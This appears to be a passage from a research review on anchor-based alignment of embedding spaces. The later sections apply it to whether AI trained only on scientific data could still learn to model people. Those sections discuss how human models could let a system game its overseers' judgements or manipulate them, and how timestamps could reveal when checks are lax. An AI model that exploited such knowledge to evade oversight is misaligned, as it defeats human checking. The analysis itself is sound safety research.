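In any one sample, however, the wrong pairs do not cancel exactly. In the plane, each anchor can be treated as an arrow of length 1 pointing at the rotation angle it implies, and the fitted rotation points in the direction of their sum. The correct arrows add up to (1 − w)n in the right direction. The random ones typically push the sum sideways by √(wn/2), and dividing this by (1 − w)n gives the error in the angle. The table shows this error when 20 percent of the pairs are wrong. The last column assumes that every wrong pair is off by the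 same 90 degrees.

| Anchors | Wrong pairs | Typical error, random mistakes | Error, identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 4.5° | 14° |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.7° | 14° |

Random mistakes matter less as the number of anchors, n, grows, because the contributions of correct pairs add up in proportion to n, while those of randomly wrong pairs add up only in proportion to √n. If the wrong pairs all share the same mistake, their contributions also add up in proportion to n, so more anchors of the same kind do not help.

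If a random fraction w of the n anchors are wrong, and n is well above the number of dimensions d, the mean squared distance between a mapped item of length 1 and its true partner is about w(d − 1)/(2(1 − w)²n). For 1,000 anchors, 20 percent of them wrong, in 300 dimensions, this is about 0.05, compared with 2 for unrelated directions. The true figure is somewhat higher because the 800 correct pairs do not cover the 300 dimensions evenly.

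With 25 anchors in 300 dimensions, there is almost no cancellation. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a single orthogonal map can send all 25 anchors close to their listed partners, including the five wrong ones. The wrong pairs then determine how the map acts along their own directions, and how well the map fits the anchors does little to reveal the mistake.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, calculated how much noise random pairing produces when both spaces vary equally in all directions. The squared entries of M/(n − 1) add up to d²/(n − 1) on average, while a perfect match with unlimited data gives d. In 300 dimensions, a perfect match gives 300, while random pairing gives about 90 with 1,000 anchors and 3,750 with 25. The noise is smaller than the value for a perfect match only when there are more anchors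 than dimensions.

### Experiments with noisy dictionaries

Yehezkel Lubin, Goldberger and Goldberg (2019), in *Aligning Vector-spaces with Noisy Supervised Lexicons*, tested the effect of wrong pairs on artificial data. They first rotated nine random points in the plane. The fit was perfect on these nine pairs, but adding one pair of unrelated points made all ten points miss their targets. They then applied a random orthogonal map to 300-dimensional English word vectors, fitted a map on 5,000 pairs and measured the error on 1,500 others. The error grew with the share of wrong pairs, and faster for an unrestricted linear map than for the Procrustes fit.

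Self-learning can work with far noisier dictionaries. Severini, Hangya and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Forget Cheap Training Signals Before Building Unsupervised Bilingual Word Embeddings*, paired English with 13 languages that use other scripts. They ran VecMap, the self-learning program of Artetxe and colleagues, from two kinds of easily obtained seed dictionary. The first contained every string found in both vocabularies, mostly punctuation marks, digits, names in Latin letters and stray English words. For the second, they converted the other language's words to Latin letters and matched them with similarly spelled English names.

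For Thai, Japanese, Kannada, Tamil and Chinese, three methods that used no pairs all scored below 1 percent. With identical strings as pairs, accuracy from English reached 37.0 percent for Chinese and 17.9 percent for Tamil, compared with 36.5 and 18.8 percent with a dictionary. The identical-string lists were much longer than the dictionaries. For Chinese, there were about 62,000 identical strings and 8,700 dictionary pairs.

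Severini and colleagues also cut the seeds to 25 or 1,000 pairs. The table shows accuracy from English in percent, using the most frequent words from each list.

| Language | No pairs | 25 dictionary pairs | 25 name pairs | 1,000 dictionary pairs | 1,000 name pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 0.07 | 16.27 | 0.00 | 17.40 | 17.80 |
| Chinese | 0.07 | 39.40 | 0.00 | 37.67 | 0.40 |
| Persian | 33.27 | 34.20 | 0.20 | 37.20 | 37.47 |
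| Russian | 48.80 | 43.07 | 47.73 | 49.27 | 49.00 |

Twenty-five reliable pairs were enough even for Tamil and Chinese, where alignment without pairs fails. For Tamil, 1,000 unreliable pairs worked as well as 1,000 reliable ones, but 25 unreliable pairs did not work at all. Besides wrong matches, the reason may be that the set of 25 contained very few usable pairs, since only 5 percent of all the Tamil name pairs consisted of words that had embeddings.

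More name pairs did not help with Chinese. Even the full list, with 6,360 usable pairs, gave an accuracy of only 0.27 percent. Severini and colleagues suspect that the method fails because Chinese characters do not represent sounds directly, which would make the whole list unreliable.

The choice of program also affects the result. *On the Robustness of Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Cross-lingual Word Embedding Learning* (Doval, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2019) compared VecMap with MUSE, the program of Conneau and colleagues. The table gives top-1 accuracy, in percent, for translation from English with embeddings trained on Wikipedia.

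| Seed | Finnish, VecMap | Finnish, MUSE | Persian, VecMap | Persian, MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 pairs | 22.4 | 19.5 | 22.8 | 19.7 |
| 1,000 pairs | 22.2 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 19.8 |
| 100 pairs | 21.6 | 0.3 | 22.7 | 6.2 |
| Identical words | 21.6 | 13.4 | 23.4 | 6.7 |
| None | 19.6 | 0.0 | 20.5 | 0.0 |

VecMap gave almost the same result from every seed, whereas MUSE needed about 1,000 clean pairs. A seed that is too small or noisy for one search procedure can therefore work for another.

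### How self-learning repairs or amplifies errors

The Persian results of Severini and colleagues show that a bad seed can be worse than none. VecMap reached 33.27 percent when it found its own starting point without any pairs, but 0.20 percent when it started from 25 name pairs.

A rough calculation shows why the outcome can change so abruptly. Suppose each language has 200,000 words spread evenly over 300 dimensions, one space is an exact rotation of the other, and the wrong pairs in the current dictionary are random. One round of self-learning fits a map to this dictionary and pairs every word with its nearest neighbour.

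| Correct pairs before the round | Average cosine similarity to the true partner | Correct pairs after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.07 | 0.05% |
| 0.5% | 0.11 | about 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.22 | about 23% |
| 5% | 0.86 | nearly 100% |

To be matched correctly, a mapped word has to be closer to its true partner than to any wrong word, and the closest of 200,000 wrong words typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.26 by chance. If more than about half a percent of the dictionary's pairs are correct, each round improves it, and two or three rounds can repair it completely. Below that level, each round makes the dictionary worse.

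The threshold is different for real languages, where wrong guesses are not random. Wrong guesses can help the search, as they probably did in the 25-pair experiments on Italian, or bias it towards a wrong map, as they did with molecules.

### Defences against wrong pairs

The simplest defence is to keep only mutual nearest neighbours, pairs of words that are each closest to the other. If a hub is the nearest neighbour of 100 words, ordinary matching adds up to 100 pairs to the dictionary, nearly all of them wrong. The mutual rule keeps at most one of those pairs, because the hub has only one nearest neighbour of its own.

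Another defence is to ignore a random share of the possible pairs in each round, as VecMap does when it starts without pairs. Vulić and colleagues found that this helps only when the starting dictionary is very noisy. Starting from 1,000 known pairs, translation from Finnish into the other 14 languages averaged a score of 0.257 with random dropping and 0.311 without it. Keeping only mutual nearest neighbours, also without dropping, raised the score to 0.329.

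Yehezkel Lubin and colleagues instead estimate which pairs are wrong. Their model assumes that the partner of a correctly paired word lies close to the word's mapped position, while the partner in a wrong pair could be anywhere in the target cloud. It alternates between two steps:

1. Given the current map, calculate for each pair the probability that it is correct, and set aside those below one half.
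2. Compute a Procrustes fit from the remaining pairs, and update the estimated share of correct pairs and the spread of both groups.

The procedure computes the first map from all the pairs. On the artificial data, it removed the error completely. The probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1, plausibly because correct and wrong pairs lie at very different distances in 300 dimensions.

Adding the model to VecMap's self-learning without known pairs raised average accuracy from 32.63 to 33.68 percent for Finnish, from 48.19 to 48.89 percent for German, and only from 48.13 to 48.20 percent for Italian. The gains are small, as one would expect if random errors largely cancel in a dictionary of thousands of pairs. The search also became faster, with the average number of rounds for Finnish falling from 988 to 502. In the English-Italian dictionary, the share of suspicious pairs, such as numbers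 and identical strings, fell from 12.1 to 4.6 percent. For example, the model rejected "dog" paired with "dog" but kept "dog" paired with the Italian "cane".

The model made a clearer difference when the researchers aligned English word vectors from the 1900s with those from the 1990s. They used every word as its own anchor, although many words had changed their meaning or use, and the model rejected 45.5 percent of the pairs. With a plain Procrustes fit, even words with a stable meaning had the wrong nearest neighbour, such as "cab" for "car" and "stepped" for "driver". After the model removed the rejected pairs, the nearest neighbour of each of these two words was the same word in the other period.

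A model that rejects wrong anchor pairs needs enough correct pairs to identify them. With 25 anchors in 300 dimensions, the first fit nearly reproduces even the wrong pairs, so their errors are hard to detect. If many wrong pairs are consistent with the same wrong map, the model may also keep them and reject the correct ones.

### Loose pairs and bunched anchors

A caption that belongs to its image can still be an imprecise anchor, because it mentions some things and leaves out others. If these differences are random, they act like the small displacements in the mathematical section, and their effect on the map shrinks in proportion to 1/n. By the same formula, if a fraction w of the pairs are random wrong ones, they do about as much harm as displacing every partner by a mean squared distance of w/(1 − w)², which is 0.31 when w is 20 percent.

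*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* fits an orthogonal map between an image encoder with 768 dimensions and a text encoder with 384. With 1,014 image-caption pairs, the correct caption ranked first among 1,000 for 24.6 percent of the test images. With about 30,000 pairs, this rose to 34.6 percent. The smaller set already had more pairs than either space had dimensions, so most of the gain probably came from averaging out imprecise captions.

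Adding anchor pairs cannot average out a difference that all captions share. For example, if no caption mentions the lighting, the anchors contain no information about how to map it.

Bunched anchors cause problems even if every pair is matched perfectly. To measure how well the anchors cover a direction, we can add up the squares of their coordinates along it. With 1,000 anchors of length 1 spread evenly over 300 dimensions, the total is about 3.3 in every direction. If the anchors are bunched and the total is only 0.1 in some directions, rotations among those directions are as uncertain as with 30 evenly spread anchors. Adding anchors from the same region hardly reduces this uncertainty, but adding a few from elsewhere can reduce it a lot. This explains why thousands of numerals determined a word map so poorly, and why choosing well-spread anchors helped in some stitching experiments.

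Reweighting, as in AnchorDOT, can stop a crowded region from dominating, but it cannot add missing information. Kordes and Dorent warn that a stronger correction relies more on directions that a few hundred anchors estimate poorly. At full strength, their comparison is equivalent to canonical correlation analysis without protection against noise.

### Languages and texts with different shapes

Wrong anchors and differently shaped spaces can both lead to poor translations, but checking the anchors does not change the shapes. Søgaard and colleagues compared the shapes directly by taking ten random samples of frequent English nouns and their Spanish translations, and linking each noun to its nearest neighbours in its own language. Only one sample had the same links in both languages, although Spanish is one of the easiest languages to align with English.

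Embedding spaces differ more between distant languages. With 5,000 known pairs and the best self-learning method, Vulić and colleagues reached an average score of 0.374 from Hungarian into 14 other languages, but only 0.148 from Thai. All the pairs came from the same lexical database, so the gap probably has more to do with the embeddings than with the dictionaries.

The number of dimensions also affects how well the shapes match. When Søgaard and colleagues reduced the embeddings from 300 dimensions to 40 and aligned them without pairs, accuracy rose from almost zero to 15.3 percent for Finnish and 24.2 percent for Greek, but fell from 81.9 to 50.3 percent for Spanish. They suspect that the 300-dimensional spaces had fitted rare peculiarities of Finnish and Greek, which fewer dimensions would remove along with details useful for Spanish.

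The text used for training can matter as much as the language. Vulić and colleagues found that even the more robust 2018 method fails without known pairs when the two languages' embeddings are trained on different kinds of text. With 500 known pairs, they got good alignments for every combination of texts they tried. So when the texts differ in subject, a search without pairs can miss a usable map even though one exists.

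Informal text caused a failure that anchors could not repair. Doval and colleagues trained embeddings on Wikipedia, on web pages or news, and on Twitter posts. Even with 8,000 pairs, VecMap's accuracy was much lower on Twitter:

| Language | Wikipedia | Web or news | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 39.6 | 34.6 | 8.7 |
| German | 28.6 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| Finnish | 22.4 | 18.9 | 0.2 |
| Persian | 22.8 | 19.6 | 0.4 |

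The Persian Twitter collection had 90 million words and the Persian Wikipedia only 48 million, so the amount of Persian text cannot explain the Persian result. The Twitter embeddings had 100 dimensions instead of 300, which may have contributed. Another cause is that people use and spell words differently on Twitter. The map translated "timeline" as "instas", a Spanish word for Instagram, and "discover" as a misspelling of the correct verb.

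### Whether image and text models agree on distances

An orthogonal map can fit well only if the two spaces have similar distances. Having the same nearest neighbours is a weaker condition. Suppose that "cat", "dog" and "car" lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line in one space and at 0, 1 and 9 in another. Each word has the same nearest neighbour in both spaces, but no rotation or reflection can make the distances match.

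Huh and colleagues argue that image and language models are becoming more similar because both represent the same world, an idea they call the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 image-text pairs. They corrected for two effects that make large models look more alike by chance. Wider models have higher chance similarity on a fixed sample, and deeper models have more layers to compare, which raises the best match between any two layers.

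To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs, recorded the best match over all layers, and repeated this many times. They counted only similarity above the level that shuffled data rarely exceeded. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA, a measure of overall similarity, and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the overlap between an item's ten nearest neighbours in each space, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Distances between nearby items did not agree after the correction either. They conclude that capable models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

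Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute the conclusion about overall shape. They show that correcting the best match over all layers can remove a real trend, because the chance level rises when a model's features spread over more directions. In one family of language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end, similarity still rose with model size after the correction. They therefore regard convergence of the overall shape as an open question.

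*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* gives the strongest argument for wider agreement. It considers models that learn to give similar embeddings to two observations of the same scene, such as two photographs or two captions. It proves that the ideal embeddings of image and text models differ only by a rotation if the models learn from the same relations between scenes, every observation fully identifies its scene, and the best solution is unique up to rotation.

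Real captions do not fully identify a scene, but the way a text model was trained still affected how closely its representations matched those of an image model. Text models were trained on different captions of the same image, on masked versions of a single caption, or to predict the next word. Each was then compared with an image model that had never seen text. On average, the text and image models shared 6.2 percent of their ten nearest neighbours with different captions, 4.7 percent with masked captions and 4.2 percent with next-word prediction. Chance was 1 percent. A larger text model, trained on several descriptions of each of 940 million web images, shared 18.4 percent with the image model DINOv2. The much larger language model Qwen2.5-72B shared 15.4 percent.

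These figures are well above chance, but even the best model shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours with DINOv2. Agreement on neighbours is therefore partial, though it grows with model ability. It also seems strongest along a few leading directions. After the best rotation, the correlation between image and text embeddings was 0.70 along the text model's first principal component but only about 0.1 by the 60th.

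According to the paper, some mismatch will also remain because a text model may use part of its space for a caption's wording, which the image does not determine. Suppose both spaces have k dimensions and vary equally along each, and let ρ measure how much of one embedding the scene explains, from 0 to 1. The paper proves that no rotation can bring the mean squared distance below 2k(1 − ρ). With 32 dimensions, ρ was 0.804 for the model trained on different captions and 0.608 for the one trained on next-word prediction, so the minimum distances were 12.6 and 25.1. The measured distances were 33.5 and 40.3, while unrelated spaces would have 64.

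### When more anchors can correct a difference in shape

More anchors bring the fitted map closer to the best orthogonal map, but not beyond it. They can help further if they make it possible to fit a more flexible map. Doval and colleagues tested this by following the orthogonal fit with an unrestricted linear map, fitted to move each word towards the midpoint between itself and its translation.

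With embeddings from web text and 8,000 pairs, the second step raised VecMap's accuracy from 18.9 to 22.3 percent for Finnish and from 14.6 to 18.2 percent for Russian. It made no difference for Spanish, whose space already matched the English one fairly well. With 1,000 pairs, it lowered accuracy for Spanish, Italian, German and Finnish. With 100 pairs, far too few to determine an unrestricted map, it reduced accuracy to zero.

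A linear map can correct for stretching, but not for every difference in shape. On Finnish Twitter, the second step with 8,000 pairs raised accuracy only from 0.2 to 1.3 percent. Non-linear maps could correct more, but they need anchors in every region they bend. They also cannot recover information that one of the spaces lacks.

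## What a few human-linked traces in scientific data could reveal

Some AI safety researchers have proposed training AI systems only on scientific and technical data, so that the systems learn as little as possible about people. Filtering would probably miss some human-linked traces, such as an author's name, an operator's note or a weekly rhythm in timestamps. Since 25 word pairs were enough to align English with Italian, a few such traces might seem enough to connect a system's scientific knowledge to knowledge of people.

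Human-linked traces could serve as anchors for an outside analyst who also has a text model. The restricted system has no second space to align with, and anchors can't supply one. It could still learn something about people directly from patterns in its data, though this usually takes far more than a few traces. No known study has trained a model on technical data with a controlled number of traces and measured what it learned about people, so the evidence comes from related experiments.

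### The case for AI that does not model people

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant set out the case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use "human model" to mean anything a system learns that represents what people want, approve of or do.

Kumar and Garrabrant mainly argue that a system's work is harder to check when the system has learned how people judge it. Suppose a system designs a transit network and engineers inspect the design. If the system knows nothing about how engineers judge designs, a design that looks good to them is probably good. If it has learned what they approve of, the design may look good only because it suits their way of judging. They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject, which makes the score a poorer measure of knowledge.

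They also argue that human models make programming errors more dangerous. A bug that reverses the goal of a puzzle solver is mostly harmless, but the same bug in a system built to satisfy human preferences could make it pursue what people most want to avoid. A system that predicts people well is also close to one that manipulates them. And a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

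A later version of the idea is called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model only on problems from these fields and inspect its inner workings to check that its reasoning stays within them. It could still do valuable work, such as predicting how proteins fold. But it could not help with tasks that require understanding people, including research on how to make other AI systems act as people intend.

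Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that the separation is hard to complete. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them, and the development process can add more. If engineers keep rejecting versions of a system that produce odd-looking designs, they will tend to end up with one whose designs look good to them, even if no version was ever given data about people. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this to have a weaker effect than building a human model into the system.

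Much scientific data also describes human bodies or behaviour, including medical scans, drug trials and studies of workplace design. A developer who kept these fields would give the system a lot of information about people, so the question of what a few traces could reveal arises only after the developer has excluded these fields.

### What filtering leaves behind

*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes data that devices generate from data that people generate intentionally. It counts computer code, mathematical formulas and image labels as human-generated. By this definition, a collection of physics papers is almost entirely human-generated, even if it contains no names.

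Instrument readings also contain human-linked traces. Laboratories often measure materials at 20 or 25 °C, roughly the temperatures people find comfortable, and gaps in a log may show when staff went home. Filtering the data with a list of forbidden words would miss these patterns.

Developers already filter training data for other reasons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sensitive personal information from all data used for pretraining, the first main stage of training a language model. This would remove a technician's phone number but not their working hours.

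*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested another filter, meant to keep a language model from learning biology related to weapons. The filter discarded every document that contained at least two of 6,178 listed terms. On labelled test documents, it missed about 2 percent of those it was meant to catch, and roughly half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from documents one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 percent of tokens. When they deliberately added more labelling errors, even a small increase made the filter much less effective.

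A filter that misses only a small share of human-linked traces can still leave many in a large collection. If a million documents contain such traces, a filter that catches 98 percent of those documents leaves 20,000. To leave only 20, it would have to catch 99.998 percent.

Foreign text in English collections is a useful comparison, because it also slips in unintentionally. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, examined six collections used to train English language models. Less than 1 percent of the text was in other languages, but in the largest case this came to 406 million tokens. One of them, C4, contained foreign text even after its creators used a language classifier to exclude it. *Continual Learning Under Language Shift* (2023) reports that a classifier identified about 3 percent of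 the examples in a Norwegian collection as English, and about 1 percent in a Danish one.

This residue included some ready-made anchors. Blevins and Zettlemoyer checked 200 lines from C4 that a classifier had marked as non-English, and four contained a text and its translation.

### Whether the residue is enough to learn from

The English models learned from the foreign text. RoBERTa did better in languages it had seen more of, with correlations ranging in strength from 0.51 to 0.69. T5 was trained on C4, where the most common foreign language made up only 0.05 percent of the data, yet it identified parts of speech in German and Portuguese better than a model deliberately trained on many languages.

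The weapons-biology filter was more successful. When O'Brien and colleagues had the filtered models rate each answer to a question separately, the models were right 24 to 27 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing and 36 percent for an unfiltered model. When the filtered models could compare all four answers, they scored 34 to 37 percent. Either some knowledge had got through the filter, or the wording of the answers gave hints. The largest models that Rathi and Radford trained on filtered data also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

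A residue of a few percent therefore does not necessarily restore a whole subject. However, these models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford warn that larger models might learn from the few samples that filtering misses.

Knowledge of people may also be harder to filter out than knowledge of weapons. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. One operator's habits are precise facts of this kind, but evidence that people sleep at night, work in groups and prefer round numbers is spread throughout technical data.

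A model may also recover information that a filter has removed. *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that deleting sensitive details such as gender or age usually fails because a model can often reconstruct them from the remaining data. Similarly, a paper's equipment, topic and phrasing may still identify its laboratory after a filter has deleted the authors' names.

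### The argument from traces to knowledge of people

The worry about a few traces depends on four premises:

1. Some human-linked traces remain after filtering.
2. They correspond to items in a space of human knowledge, such as the embedding space of a text model.
3. A few such pairs are enough to align the two spaces.
4. Alignment connects what the system knows to knowledge of people.

The filtering studies leave little doubt that traces would remain. Whether they correspond to items in a text model depends on the type of trace. An operator's note such as "pump noisy again" is ordinary language, so a text model can represent it well. A surname is less suitable because its position in technical data reflects research topics and co-authors, while its position in general text reflects everyone with that name. This difference affects all surnames, so the error is systematic and adding more surnames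 would not average it out.

Small sets of name pairs also proved unreliable as anchors in word translation.

A weekly rhythm is a pattern across thousands of records, so it has no single position that an analyst could pair with the word "weekend".

A few pairs are enough only under certain conditions. The 25 word pairs worked because the search could also use two large vocabularies with similar shapes. Similar searches mostly failed on CT scans and molecules.

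On the CT scans, a likely cause was that the directions shared by scans and reports accounted for little of the variance. If human content were filtered out, the directions related to people would probably account for little variance too. A search for the best overall match would then depend almost entirely on technical variation rather than on the traces.

The last premise depends on who has the second space.

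### The analyst and the restricted system

An analyst can run both the restricted model and an ordinary text model. The analyst can use the traces or other shared items as anchors to fit a map from the restricted model's space to the text model's space, and then describe the restricted model's internal vectors in words. This could help with oversight, for example by showing whether the restricted model represents the people who operate it. Fitting the map doesn't change the restricted model, so the model learns nothing about people from it.

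Such readings can mislead. "Stress", "attraction" and "bond" have both technical and social meanings, so a vector for mechanical stress might land near text about anxiety. A map also sends every vector somewhere, even if nothing in the text model corresponds to it. As a check, the analyst could shuffle the anchor pairs and fit the map again. If the new map produces just as many readings about people, the original readings are probably not evidence of what the model has learned.

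The restricted system, by contrast, has only its own space. A Procrustes fit needs a partner vector in a second space for every anchor, and the system has none. To the system, a technician's name is just a string that tends to occur in certain maintenance records, and it can't supply the missing space.

In word translation, for example, a system that had read only English would learn just 25 Italian words from 25 translations. Artetxe and colleagues could translate many more with the same number because they also had vectors for the rest of the Italian vocabulary.

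*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment that illustrates the same point. Researchers trained a language model on text stating that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German. When they prompted the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. The statements could not have taught the model German, but they were enough because it already knew the language.

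Rathi and Radford measured a similar difference. They took models that had never learned from medical text and a model whose medical knowledge they had suppressed after training, then trained them all on medical text until each matched an ordinary model. The model whose training data had medical tokens removed needed 13 times as much text as the one with suppressed knowledge. It apparently takes much less data to restore access to existing knowledge than to build it from nothing.

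The filtered models could still separate medical words from others almost as well as an unfiltered model, but they did poorly at separating neurology from infectious disease. A restricted system might likewise detect that human-linked items are unusual but little else about them.

### Twenty traces in 64 dimensions

Suppose an analyst describes each space by 64 principal components and finds 20 usable traces. Along the strongest direction that the spaces share, the squared correlation is 0.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71. The number of pairs needed to detect this direction by canonical correlation analysis is

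64 × (1 + 1/0.5) = 192.

The analyst has about a tenth of that, far too few to tell a real correlation from chance.

At this strength, detection takes three pairs per dimension, so 20 traces are enough for at most six dimensions. Keeping only the six largest principal components would probably not help, because in technical data they are unlikely to include the variation related to people.

A directly fitted orthogonal map would be incomplete too, since twenty exact anchors would determine only 1,070 of its 2,016 parameters. On average, 20/64 of a new item's squared length would lie in the dimensions that the anchors span, so its cosine similarity to its true partner would average about 0.31. These traces are far from exact, so the actual similarity would be lower.

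Twenty traces could still support a rough guess about one strong property. Suppose ten traces come from university laboratories and ten from companies, and the two groups differ by 1.5 standard deviations along one direction. An analyst who estimates this direction by subtracting one group's average from the other's would rank a random university record above a random company record about 66 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the true direction would give 86 percent.

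The traces might also start a search, as 10 or 15 pairs did in some experiments on images and documents. But the two spaces in those experiments had much more in common than a technical model and a general text model would have on human matters.

### Technical words as anchors

The analyst may not need human-linked traces. A model trained on scientific papers and a general text model both have vectors for thousands of the same numerals, units and chemical names. With 2,000 of these shared terms as anchors in 64 dimensions, the largest chance correlation would be only about 0.35, and a true correlation of 0.71 would appear as about 0.73. Deleting every author's name would therefore do little to prevent the analyst from aligning the technical content.

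The anchor words have to be varied. Numerals alone were poor anchors for word maps, but a mixture of units, materials, organisms and instruments should cover more directions in the representation space. If the restricted model processes raw measurements instead of text, the analyst needs another kind of anchor, such as the organ measurements that Sun and colleagues used for CT scans.

A map fitted on technical words may not extend to human matters, and experiments on other topics give mixed evidence. Moschella and colleagues found that Wikipedia sentences were good enough anchors for classifying product reviews. But Gorbett and Jana's map, fitted on general text, did poorly on encyclopedia topics until they added 64 texts from the task.

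A rough calculation shows when human-linked traces would matter. Suppose the 2,000 technical words have only a hundredth as much variance along directions related to people as along other directions. For fitting a linear map, they then provide as much information about the people-related directions as 20 anchors that vary fully along them. Adding 20 human-linked traces would double this information while increasing the number of anchors by only 1 percent. The traces are therefore unnecessary for aligning technical content but could be valuable for reading anything the model has learned about people.

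Even a perfect map can show only what the restricted model represents. If the model has learned nothing about friendship, none of its vectors corresponds to the word "friendship", and any vector mapped near that word is there by accident.

### When the system meets human text

If the restricted system later learns from human text, it can begin to form a space of human knowledge. The technical words it already knows would serve as fixed reference points, like the known translations in the method of Ormazabal and colleagues. In the sentence "The tired technician misread the pressure gauge", for example, it would know what pressure and gauges are and would have to work out only the rest. The system would have plenty of these anchors, so the amount of human text would limit what it could learn.

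A small amount of text can teach a model something. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early language model that picked up some basic French from short passages that occasionally appeared in its English training documents. Learning a whole subject takes much more text. O'Brien and colleagues filtered a subject out of their models' training data, and the models still showed substantial resistance to learning it after further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed.

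A model can use a text more easily than it can learn a subject from it. The same filtered models answered questions about weapons-related biology well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A restricted system with a search tool might use information about people in the same way. But the filtered models had already been trained on a great deal of ordinary English. A system trained only on technical data might not understand a passage about people, and would probably need much more text at first.

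Human text can reach the system through instructions, users' questions or written feedback. Even wordless feedback, such as approval or rejection of the system's designs, contains information about the people who give it. This creates a conflict for developers, because the more they train a system on their own judgements, the more useful it is for the system to model them.

A ready-made component can also bring back what a filter removed. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on data without any images that an automatic judge had marked as unsafe. They tested the generators with 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were designed to elicit unsafe images, and 16.6 percent of the results were unsafe. Removing every training image that any of four judges had flagged lowered this only to 13.6 percent. The team had not trained the text encoder on the filtered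 data. Replacing it with one designed for safety lowered the rate from 16.6 to 9.6 percent. The text encoder evidently contributed to the unsafe results, though the image generator also seemed able to combine harmless elements into unsafe pictures.

A restricted scientific system that used an ordinary language model to read its instructions would have a similar weakness. The language model would contain a complete space of human knowledge, and the connection between the two parts would have to align their technical content for the instructions to work. The argument from a few anchors would then become a realistic concern, because the language model would supply the structure that the scientific system lacked.

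### Learning about people without alignment

A system can also infer facts from scattered evidence within a single space. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this by training GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five places with code names such as "City 50337". No document identified the places, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from them. After about 5,000 examples per place, the model did better than the baseline when asked which city a place was, which country it was in, or what people eat there.

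In principle, three exact distances are usually enough to locate a point on a globe, but they contain no information about food. The model could answer questions about food because it had already learned about Paris and the other cities from ordinary text. A system without that knowledge could have worked out where City 50337 is, but not what people eat there.

Later findings also depend on earlier knowledge. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to give 19th-century bird names and that then behaved in general as if it were from that century. The bird names could have this effect only because the model already knew about the period.

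Some patterns require no such background. In another experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, models learned from individual coin flips whether a coin was biased. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classifies this kind of learning as induction, or finding a common pattern in a set of observations. Treutlein and colleagues found this learning unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complex structures. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and current models are far more capable than either.

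A restricted system could detect a weekly rhythm in timestamps much as one detects a biased coin, by counting outcomes over many trials. If an instrument's use did not depend on the day, 2/7 of its records, or 28.6 percent, would fall on weekends. Suppose the true share is 25 percent. With 20 independent timestamps, the difference is about a third of the standard error, so the system could not distinguish it from chance. With 4,000, the difference is five standard errors, which is clear evidence of a rhythm.

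The system could then predict when someone will load new samples or check its results, without knowing what a person is or why the cycle lasts seven days. In Kumar and Garrabrant's terms, this would already be a simple human model. It could matter for safety if the system learned when people check its work less carefully. Removing names and notes would not prevent this, because the evidence is in thousands of ordinary records.
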